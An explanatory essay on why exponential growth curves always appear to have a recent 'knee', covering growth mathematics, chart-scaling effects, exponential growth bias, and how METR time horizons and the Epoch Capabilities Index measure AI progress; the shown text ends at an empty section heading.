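# Why every point on an exponential curve looks like the inflection point

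## Exponential, S-shaped and runaway growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. Examples include money at compound interest and bacteria with enough food, and populations, traffic and computing power have grown roughly this way over long stretches. A chart of such growth usually looks flat on the left and steep on the right, so people often conclude that growth is taking off now and call the present an "inflection point". Sometimes they are right, because some growth rates do rise. Often the impression comes from the chart's axes, and a chart drawn ten years earlier would have looked the same. Most growth eventually levels off, and in mathematics the inflection point of such a curve is where it stops getting steeper and begins to flatten.

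### Growth rate and doubling time

The simplest model of exponential growth makes the speed of increase proportional to the size already reached. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an animal population, where the gap between the birth rate and the death rate sets the growth rate. Write r for that rate and A0 for the starting size. The size at time t is then

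A(t) = A0 · e^(rt)

where e is the constant 2.718. The doubling time is the value of t at which e^(rt) reaches 2, and that is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. The starting size has dropped out, so going from 1 to 2 takes exactly as long as going from one million to two million.

An explainer at gui.do uses the example of $100 growing at 5% a year, which becomes $105 after one year and $110.25 after two. Continuing the series gives $200 after a little over 14 years, $400 after 28 and $800 after about 43. (The r in the formula compounds continuously, so 5% a year corresponds to an r of 0.0488, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0488, or 14.2 years.) The growth rate is always 5%, but the first year adds $5 and the year after the third doubling adds $40.

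Each doubling adds about as much growth as all the earlier ones combined. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, the last step adds 32, while all the earlier steps together add 31. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this property to explain why exponential growth seems slow and then explosive. The property holds for every doubling, including the ones that now look flat. According to the same paper, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by over 200% a year, which means it slightly more than triples.

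### The logarithmic scale

On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at even spacing. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives

ln A = ln A0 + rt

which is the equation of a straight line with slope r. The place where the curve seemed to turn from flat to steep, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil called the knee, is gone.

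A much-discussed chart from the evaluator METR plots the *time horizons* of AI systems against their release dates. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. As Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) explain in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, this is the same as fitting an exponential to the time horizon itself. In METR's original fit, time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019.

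A logarithmic scale is useful because the line bends when the percentage growth rate changes. The line steepens when growth speeds up and flattens when it slows, even if the absolute gains are still the largest on record.

### The S-curve

Bacteria run out of food and markets run out of customers. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the standard formula for growth that meets a limit, the *logistic curve*, as a model of population in the 1830s and 1840s:

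A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The symbol r is the growth rate at the start, when the quantity A is still far below K. The date t0 is the midpoint, when A is half of K. At any moment the growth rate is r(1 − A/K), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When A is a tenth of K, the growth rate is still 90% of r, and when A is half of K, it is 50% of r.

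The table follows two quantities that start at 1 and at first double about once a year. One grows exponentially, and the other follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After five years and five doublings, the exponential and logistic curves differ by 3%, which is less than the measurement error in most real data. By year 12 the exponential is five times as large as the logistic. This is why fitting a logistic curve to early data is so unreliable.

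The absolute gain per year is the growth rate times the size, rA(1 − A/K). It is largest at t0, when A is half of K, so the S-curve is steepest there. An observer who judged by the size of the latest gains would be most impressed just as those gains begin to shrink. On a logarithmic scale the slowdown is visible earlier, because the line bends downward from the start, though at first by too little to see.

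### Growth whose doubling time shrinks

Growth is *superexponential* when the doubling time keeps getting shorter. On a logarithmic scale the line bends upward. The simplest case is *hyperbolic* growth:

A(t) = 1 / (T − t)

T is a fixed date. If T is year 4, the value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 at year 2, 1 at year 3, 2 at year 3.5 and 4 at year 3.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before year 4, when the formula divides by zero. The relative growth rate at each moment equals the current size, so the quantity grows faster in percentage terms as it gets larger.

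Ord describes a 1985 toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that has these same doubling times. In the model, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the researchers, which halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

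The doubling-time formula ln 2 / r doesn't apply to runaway growth, because r keeps changing. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an initial growth rate that corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months. The rate then rises with the size of the quantity, with a modest exponent of 0.39 used for illustration. The first doubling takes 3.94 months, and the modeled quantity becomes infinite after 16.65 months. A forecast that assumes the current doubling time will hold therefore predicts later doublings too late.

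Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Researchers treat the date when a hyperbola reaches infinity as one before which the model must fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and, as Li and colleagues recount, their formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A hyperbola, like an exponential, can still be a good fit for the early part of something that later flattens.

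Superexponential growth does not have to reach infinity by any finite date. Ord gives the example of a quantity A that increases at a speed of A times the logarithm of A. It squares at equal intervals: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Its doubling time shrinks toward zero, but its value is finite at every date. He also argues that when growth comes from a feedback loop and each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, so the curve cannot reach infinity however large the steps. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to show that growth will run away by a particular year.

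### Two meanings of "inflection point"

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve's bend changes direction, meaning that the second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes) switches sign. A logistic curve has one, at t0, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. An exponential has none, because its second derivative, r²A, is positive at every date. The hyperbola has none either.

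The business sense came later. Dictionary.com's entry *inflection point* credits it to Andrew Grove of the chipmaker Intel and dates it to about 2006, but Grove (1998), in *Keynote Transcript*, was already telling an audience of management scholars about "Strategic Inflection Points", major changes in a firm's competitive environment that force it to change its strategy. He used the term roughly in its geometric sense, for a change in curvature after which the firm either climbs to new heights or declines. The press mostly uses it only for the climb. Status-Q's *Reflections on Inflections* (2019), a blog post complaining about this habit, suggests that business writers are thinking of the sharp bend in a hockey stick.

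At a mathematical inflection point, a curve can switch from bending downward to bending upward, or the reverse. If a firm's sales gains had been shrinking and then began to grow again, the turn would be an inflection point in both the mathematical and the popular sense. But the charts people describe as showing an inflection point have usually curved upward all along. Here, "takeoff point" means the popular sense, a date after which growth is faster than before.

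On 25 February 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, used both terms in one sentence of the company's results: "Computing demand is growing exponentially — the agentic AI inflection point has arrived" (NVIDIA, 2026). Read mathematically, this is a contradiction, because an exponential curve has no inflection point. He evidently meant that demand for AI agents had taken off, a claim in which he has a commercial interest because NVIDIA sells the computing. On 4 January the programmer Willison (2026) had used the phrase more specifically. The coding models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt to him like "an inflection point" because incremental improvements had carried them over an invisible line, past which they could solve many harder programming problems. By May the phrase had become a label, as in *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website.

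### What the phrase can claim

"We are at the inflection point" can mean that absolute gains are getting larger, that the growth rate has risen, or that growth is about to slow. Each claim needs different evidence and leads to a different forecast.

An exponential always adds more in each period than in the one before. NVIDIA's yearly revenue went from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026, a gain of $85 billion or 65%. Another year of growth at the same rate would add about $141 billion, which would look like a takeoff on a chart even though the growth rate had not changed. Willison's observation is also compatible with steady growth, since an exponential that keeps going will cross any fixed threshold of usefulness on some particular day. That day matters a great deal to programmers, but it isn't evidence that the curve has changed.

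The claim that the growth rate has risen is much stronger, and it is the one "takeoff" ought to imply. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue grew by an average of 13% a quarter over the first three quarters of that year and by 20% in the last. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is thin, because it compares one quarter with an average that could hide an earlier jump. The two claims often appear in the same text. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that "the takeoff has started" and predicted that technological progress would keep accelerating. He also described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If that curve is an exponential, its growth rate is constant and there is no point at which a takeoff starts.

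In the mathematical sense, an inflection point signals a coming slowdown. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, four days before Altman's post, which would mean the steepest part of the rise was already over. They offered the date to show how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth are, not as a forecast of their own.

Calling growth "exponential" or "logistic" can therefore imply a forecast that no one has argued for. Splained's blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick for calling AI progress exponential eight times in one essay, when he had conceded in a social media post that "technically" he meant logistic. The complaint is reasonable, but Splained goes too far in treating "logistic" as a prediction of slower improvement from now on. A logistic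 curve produces larger gains every year until it reaches half its ceiling, so the forecast depends on where the ceiling is, which the word "logistic" doesn't specify.

### Steps for judging a claim

Someone who meets a rising curve and a claim about the present moment can work through the following steps.

1. Redraw the chart over other periods and on a logarithmic scale, and see whether the knee stays at the same date.
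2. Check what quantity the chart shows, and whether its scale has a built-in maximum or stretches some gains more than others.
3. Fit an exponential and an S-curve to the same early data, and judge both by later data that played no part in the fit.
4. Look at technologies that once rose in a similar way, including those that kept going.
5. Ask how likely it is that an observer with no special information would happen to live at the turning point.
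6. Test whether the growth rate has risen, allowing the trend to change at some date and comparing that with an unbroken line.
7. If it has risen, find out whether the change is a one-off jump or a lasting new rate, and look for a cause that could keep it going.

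## Checking whether the knee lies in the data or in the axes

The knee on a chart of exponential growth comes from the axes. We can prove this with one line of algebra, and with a little more we can predict where on the page the knee will appear.

### Moving along the curve only rescales it

Take the exponential e^(rt) and look at it s years later. By the rule for adding exponents,

e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) · e^(rt)

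The factor e^(rs) does not contain t, so moving the chart's window forward s years multiplies every value by the same number. Charting software usually sets the top of the vertical axis at or near the largest value shown, which in effect divides every value by the largest one and cancels the common factor. Two charts of the same exponential over equally long periods are therefore identical except for the numbers on the axes.

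Suppose a quantity runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over one period, and the vertical axis of its chart ends at the highest value. Dividing by 16 gives plotted heights of 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Ten doublings later the quantity runs 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 16,384, and dividing by 16,384 gives the same five heights.

Exponentials are the only continuous curves whose equally long stretches all look the same when each is scaled to its own maximum. So if two equally long stretches of a series look clearly different after this scaling, the growth rate was not constant across them.

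### Where the knee falls

The eye puts the knee roughly where the curve bends most sharply, and the mathematical measure of bending is curvature. Draw the chart in a square with sides of length 1, with the vertical axis starting at zero and the largest value at the top. Write x for the share of the way across, and g for the growth rate times the length of the period, which comes to 0.693 for each doubling on the chart. The plotted curve is

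h(x) = e^(g(x − 1))

Its slope, m, is g times h, and its second derivative is g times m. Curvature is the second derivative divided by (1 + m²)^(3/2), which here gives

g · m / (1 + m²)^(3/2)

This is largest when 1 + m² = 3m², so when m = 1/√2, a slope of about 35 degrees. Setting g · e^(g(x − 1)) equal to 1/√2 and solving for x gives the position of the knee:

x = 1 − ln(g√2) / g

The knee's position on the chart depends only on how many doublings the chart covers, not on the calendar date or the unit of measurement.

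| Doublings on the chart | Total growth | Position of the knee, from the left | Height of the curve there | Distance from the right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 54% | 20% of the top | 2.3 doublings |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 67% | 10% of the top | 3.3 doublings |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 79% | 5% of the top | 4.3 doublings |

The knee, the point where the curve bends most sharply, is always at least 48% of the way across the chart, and it is that far left only when the chart covers just under three doublings. On a chart that covers one doubling or less, the knee is at or beyond the right-hand edge and the curve looks almost straight. Since most charts end in the present, the knee nearly always appears in the recent past.

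The position of the knee also depends on the chart's shape. For a curve that doubles ten times, the knee is 67% of the way across a square chart, but 77% of the way across a chart twice as wide as it is tall.

Suppose a quantity stood at 1 at the start of 1965 and doubled every three years. In 1995 someone charts the previous thirty years, which is ten doublings. The value has reached 1,024, and the knee falls in early 1985, when the value was about 105. They might reasonably report that little happened until the mid-1980s, when growth took off. In 2025 someone else charts the thirty years since 1995. The value has passed one million, the curve has the same shape, and the knee falls in early 2015. If the second person extended the chart back to 1965, everything on the first chart would lie in the bottom 0.1% of the new one, including the supposed takeoff of 1985.

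The same geometry explains Altman's remark that the curve of progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. On a ten-doubling chart, the curve leaves the left edge at an angle of 0.4 degrees and reaches the right edge at 82 degrees, whatever years the chart covers. With the present at height 1, the curve stood at about 0.001 ten doublings ago and will stand at 1,024 ten doublings from now. Altman adds that a description of 2025 would probably have sounded crazier in 2020 than his predictions for 2030 sounded when he wrote. His account fairly describes how it feels to live through exponential growth. But only the part of the curve behind us has been observed, and the algebra cannot show that any real series will stay exponential.

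### Kurzweil's knee

The best-known claim that we are at the knee of an exponential curve comes from Kurzweil (2005). In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the pace of major innovation and the capacity of information technology were both "beginning to reach" the knee. He defined the knee as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", after which the trend soon becomes explosive. On the next page, he labeled the knee on a chart with ordinary axes. The vertical axis, "Technology Capability", runs from 0 to 160 with no stated unit.

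The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson explained what is wrong with this the year before the book came out. Replying to a reader under his blog post *Accelerating Change and Societal Shock*, which praised Kurzweil's forthcoming argument, Jurvetson (2004) wrote that for almost any issue the knee seems to have occurred in the recent past. He added that an exponential has no knee, as a logarithmic plot makes obvious. If the same curve is plotted again five years later, the apparent knee "will have moved forward 5 years".

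When a chart always covers the same number of years, the knee moves forward exactly as far as the chart's end date. Many charts instead keep their starting date and grow longer, so the knee moves a little less. For a quantity that doubles every five years, extending a 50-year chart by five years moves the knee forward by about 4.3 years.

Jurvetson also noticed that successful companies gain from the illusion, because they can usually point to a recent event, often their own founding or a product launch, as the cause of the knee. Many writers and bankers used to date the start of the internet to when the browser company Netscape went public. Fast-growing fields always have a recent event that can be given this role. If a quantity doubles every seven months, as AI time horizons did in METR's original fit, the knee on a chart of ten doublings appears about 23 months before the day the chart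 is drawn. Whenever someone draws it, some celebrated AI model will have come out around the time of the knee.

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He concluded that the knee depends on which values an observer considers high, though he was willing to use such thresholds to guess how far off a curve's ceiling might be.

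Kurzweil acknowledges that an exponential looks like a straight line over a brief period, and that even at the singularity, his name for a future period of extremely rapid change, there is no discontinuity and growth rates remain finite. To defend the knee, he has to argue that the growth rate itself is rising, and he does. He claims that the pace of major innovation doubles every decade, and he describes the growth of computing as "double" exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. His statement that exponential trends a thousand years ago were so slow that they looked like no trend at all also depends on a rising growth rate, because on a plain exponential the yearly percentage change would have been the same then as now.

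Even if Kurzweil is right that the growth rate is rising, that doesn't produce a knee at the present. The logarithm of a double exponential is an exponential, so his curve would bend upward on a logarithmic scale and seem to have a knee there too. That knee would also move forward each time someone redrew the chart.

### Why the impression persists

People who know the algebra still see takeoffs in exponential curves, partly because a linear axis correctly shows absolute gains. The last doubling fills the top half of the chart, and on a chart of ten doublings, the first five share the bottom 3%.

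People also badly underestimate compounding, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In a classic 1975 experiment by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it (Teichman and Zamir, 2022).

A later experiment uses the ten-doubling case. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities, all from outside science and engineering. The test took place online in March 2020, when the country's schools and non-essential shops were closed. The students read that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease, and they answered without calculators. One group was told that cases grew by 26% a day and had to estimate the number after 30 days. The correct answer is about one million.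 The median answer was 15,000, a level the disease would pass on day 12, and 90% of the group guessed too low.

When the same growth was described to other groups as "doubles every 3 days", the median answer rose to 256,000, and the share who guessed too low fell to 67%. With either description, the median answer to how long it would take to reach a million cases was 30 days, which is correct. So people's intuition is much better when they think in doubling times and ask about dates. Students who knew about the bias still made large underestimates.

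Showing people more data does not reduce the bias either. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, gave 128 psychology students in Leiden series of numbers such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked them to continue each series within 20 seconds. Some students saw the same stretch of growth as three numbers and others as five or seven, and those who saw more numbers gave lower answers. For the slowest-growing series, the lines fitted to their answers imply typical estimates of about 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven, while the exponential reaches about 8,100. Earlier work by the same group had found that people correctly multiply by a constant factor, but that the factor is far too small, roughly 1.2 for a series that grows 2.7-fold at each step.

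People also misjudge exponential growth that has already happened. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases in their country on each of the last five days. The average estimates lay close to a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. In another of their studies, participants who worked out a fifteen-day forecast in steps of three days, the length of one doubling, reached a final figure 173% higher than those who guessed in one go.

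The participants in these experiments were not asked to say when a takeoff began, so the link to the knee is an inference, though a natural one. Someone who expects roughly steady gains will find that an exponential keeps beating expectations, and the obvious explanation is that something changed recently. The American participants would have found the true curve flatter at the start and steeper at the end than they had imagined. Someone who expects steady gains will be surprised again at every later date, and each time there will be a new possible cause.

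### Thresholds in real units

The best defence of the knee starts from the fact that the choice of unit on the vertical axis often matters, which the argument so far has ignored. We can compare the number of patients with the number of hospital beds, or a machine's chess strength with that of the best human player. Levels like these can matter in themselves, and the date when the curve crosses one does not depend on how anyone draws the chart.

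Suppose a hospital has 1,000 beds and 125 patients, and the number of patients doubles every three days. The hospital is full on day nine. On day 12 there are 1,000 people without a bed, and on day 15 there are 3,000. The number of patients has no knee, but the number of people without a bed is zero for nine days and then rises rapidly. That knee is at day nine on any choice of axes.

A constant growth rate can explain both of Kurzweil's own examples. In one, a lake owner waits for months while lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of the water. He goes on vacation, and seven doublings later the pads have covered the lake and killed the fish. The pads doubled as fast in the early months as in the last weeks, and the lake filled when it did because it had a fixed size. In the other, Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later.

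For a quantity that starts at A0 and grows at rate r, the date when it reaches a level B is

t = ln(B / A0) / r

The students in the Swiss experiment were estimating this date when they said how long it would take to reach a million cases. By the same formula, 974 cases growing at 26% a day become a million after 30 days. Raising the threshold to two million adds only three days. Cutting the growth rate to 9% a day delays the millionth case until day 80.

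So "we have reached the knee" can be true if it means that the curve has just passed a level that matters. Willison's remark about coding models is a claim of this sort. Such a claim has to name the level and the unit, which Kurzweil's chart of "Technology Capability" does not do. Crossing the level is no reason to expect faster growth afterwards. (The exception is a level that feeds back into growth, such as machines good enough to do the research that improves them. That would be a genuine speed-up, and it needs evidence of its own.)

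Choosing the threshold after the fact is also a problem. A rising curve crosses many levels that somebody cares about, and people think most about the ones it crossed recently. Modis says that defining the knee as a level most observers consider high is "clearly a source of bias". A threshold chosen before the curve reaches it is much better evidence than one chosen afterwards.

### Redrawing the chart

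The first of two checks is to replot the data on a logarithmic scale, which also helps people forecast. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), an experiment with 122 participants, people underestimated growth most on ordinary axes, while their forecasts from logarithmic axes came close to the target.

The second check is to redraw the chart as it would have looked ten years earlier. This means deleting the last ten years of data, starting ten years further back to keep the period the same length, and fitting the vertical axis to the largest remaining value. If the knee moves back by about ten years, the original knee came from the axes. For a series that doubles in months, the shift should be only three or four doublings. If only a picture of the chart is available, the table above gives a rough substitute for this check. Any exponential would appear to take off two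 to four doublings before the right-hand edge, so a claimed takeoff there is what the axes alone would produce.

The two parts test different things, as an example with a real speed-up shows. Suppose a quantity doubled every ten years until 2000 and has doubled every three years since. On a chart with ordinary axes drawn in 2025 and covering the last thirty years, the knee appears in 2015. At the true turning point in 2000, the curve stands at 0.3% of the chart's height and its direction changes by less than one degree, too little to see. A thirty-year chart drawn in 2015 would show the knee in 2005.

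The knee moved by ten years, so its position is not evidence of a takeoff at either date. On a logarithmic scale, however, both charts show a straight line that gets steeper in 2000, when growth rose from about 7% a year to about 26%.

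## Choosing the quantity and the scale

Replotting on a logarithmic scale only helps if a percentage increase in the plotted quantity is meaningful, as it is for numbers of people, dollars or kilowatt-hours. A percentage increase in a test score or an index may not be meaningful, and then the shape of the curve depends on how somebody chose to number the scale.

### One series, several shapes

Suppose a car maker's five successive models burn 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 liters of fuel per 100 kilometers. Consumption falls by the same amount each time, so its chart is a straight line. The distance the same cars travel on one liter rises from 10 kilometers to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, which is a hyperbola that would reach infinity with the sixth model. Both charts are correct. The straight line shows how the fuel bill changes for a driver who covers a fixed distance, and the hyperbola shows how far a driver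 can get on one tank.

The same trick works for any series that keeps rising. Each value occurs only once, so we can relabel it with the number of years since the start, and the series becomes a straight line that rises by one unit a year. If we use the square of the number of years instead, the curve bends upward, and if we use the square root, it bends downward. Mathematicians call these relabelings monotone transformations because they keep larger values larger.

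Every such relabeling preserves the order of the values and the date when the series crosses a given level. Percentage growth stays the same only if we change nothing but the size of the unit, as from hours to minutes, because moving the zero changes every percentage. To say that something grows exponentially, or that its growth rate has risen, we therefore need a true zero and a unit that means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

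### How the two main charts of AI progress are built

AI progress is a straight line on a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and an exponential on a chart of METR's time horizon. The research organization Epoch AI computes the ECI by combining many AI tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older type.

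Epoch uses item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Every AI model has a capability C and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. If p is the share of a benchmark that the model gets right, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, two raise it to 88% and three to 95%. Equal steps in capability produce smaller and smaller gains in score near the top, and the index corrects for this. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores. The zero and the size of a point are set by convention, which is why the table can list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no margin of error for either. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to say that GPT-5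 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

METR starts from tasks instead, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures how long skilled people need for each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until this autumn. Typically about four people attempted a task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. METR runs each AI six times on each task, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure. For each AI, METR then fits a curve to the chance of success p on tasks that take a person time t:

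ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the probability of success, p, is one half. The logistic curve here shows how a single AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, whereas the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the horizons of successive models runs over calendar time. METR uses release dates only to place the points on the chart, so it found the exponential trend rather than assuming it.

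METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons are based on how long tasks take a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having even odds on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

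The two formulas have the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. So if both measures track the same improvement, a straight line on ECI should appear as an exponential in hours. We can check this with four models, using the other three horizons from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

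| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon | ECI points per doubling of the horizon, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours | 2.1 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, each doubling of the horizon came with a gain of four to five ECI points. At that rate, 14 points a year is about three doublings a year, or one every four months, which is close to METR's recent trend. Up to GPT-5, then, the charts show nearly the same progress on two scales, and someone can make AI progress look steady or explosive by choosing between them. Opus 4.6 departs from the pattern, but its horizon is very uncertain. At the lower end of METR's range, 5.3 hours, the last figure in the table would be 4.1.

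*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart follows almost automatically from METR's assumption of a logistic curve. This is half right. The tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours, so solving a few percent more of them multiplies a model's horizon. But the fit doesn't determine how many months developers need to produce such a model. If they had stalled for two years, the chart would show a plateau.

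Nguyen and Fithian found a more specific fault when they refitted the data from 26 AIs with a curve that was free to bend. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and o1's was 40, so the leading models crossed this easier range in 2023 and 2024. Their horizons would have risen fast there even if the models had been improving at a constant pace. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

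Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, in which case its times for the long tasks are too short and horizons have grown faster than its chart shows.

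### Whether AI capability has a scale at all

A more radical objection is that AI capability has no good scale for the vertical axis. On this view, our measures let us rank AI models but not determine the size of the gaps between them, just as a four-star hotel is better than a two-star one but not necessarily twice as good. A gain from 10% to 20% on a benchmark may be a smaller or larger advance than a gain from 80% to 85%.

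ECI may not fully solve this, because its equal steps come from the logistic formula, which Epoch assumes fits every benchmark. Other formulas could fit about as well and would space the models differently. Part of the faster rise in ECI could also come from the choice of tests, since from 2024 on researchers wrote many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best.

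The time a person needs could itself grow exponentially with difficulty, because someone who finds a problem slightly too hard may need ten times as long. In that case an exponential in hours is a straight line in difficulty, even though hours look like a safer scale because they have a true zero. Hours also give odd results as a measure of capability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to hours, it would have grown more in those two and a half months than in the whole previous history of computing.

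The last point proves less than it seems to. Every doubling has this property, and nobody finds it absurd when a company's revenue more than doubles, because every dollar is worth the same. The example shows that hours are not the same as capability, and METR does not claim that they are.

The objection is valid against the claim that "AI capability is growing exponentially", which specifies no unit, but it is much weaker against claims about a named quantity. Lee calculates that if horizons keep doubling every six or seven months, models will complete software tasks that take humans 40 hours in 2027. Whether that forecast comes true doesn't depend on how the horizons are plotted.

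The objection seriously weakens claims of a speed-up, because a stretched part of the scale can look like one. A real change of pace happens at a particular date, but a distortion appears whenever models reach the stretched part of the scale. If the scale is stretched around 30 minutes, weaker models that reach 30 minutes a year later will seem to speed up then too. If strong and weak models all speed up in the same month, starting from different levels, the scale is not the cause.

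### When the measure runs out

A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, so its curve must flatten even if the models keep improving. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice quiz on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. On a chart, these scores make AI progress look like an S-curve, although the leading models' horizons grew from minutes to hours over the same years.

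METR's measure has no maximum, but it becomes imprecise once a model solves most of the longest tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. When the model solves most of the longest ones, little is left to put an upper limit on the estimate. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that METR also had to guess more often how long the long tasks take humans.

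In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the same company, Anthropic. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the measurement could not distinguish a model that was on trend from one eleven months ahead or behind. METR's chart now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

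In principle METR only needs to add longer tasks, but these are expensive. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000. Few experienced programmers can also leave their jobs for a month to attempt one.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR released a longer suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original fit. At the new pace, horizons grow roughly tenfold every year.

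The new suite also has open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. METR staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by trial and error on problems a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Such training is harder when success is vague or takes long to confirm.

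Models have also improved on judgment tasks. On evaluation design, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But these ratings only give an order, so nobody can use them to compute a doubling time or tell whether this improvement was faster than the one in coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

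### Horizons on real work

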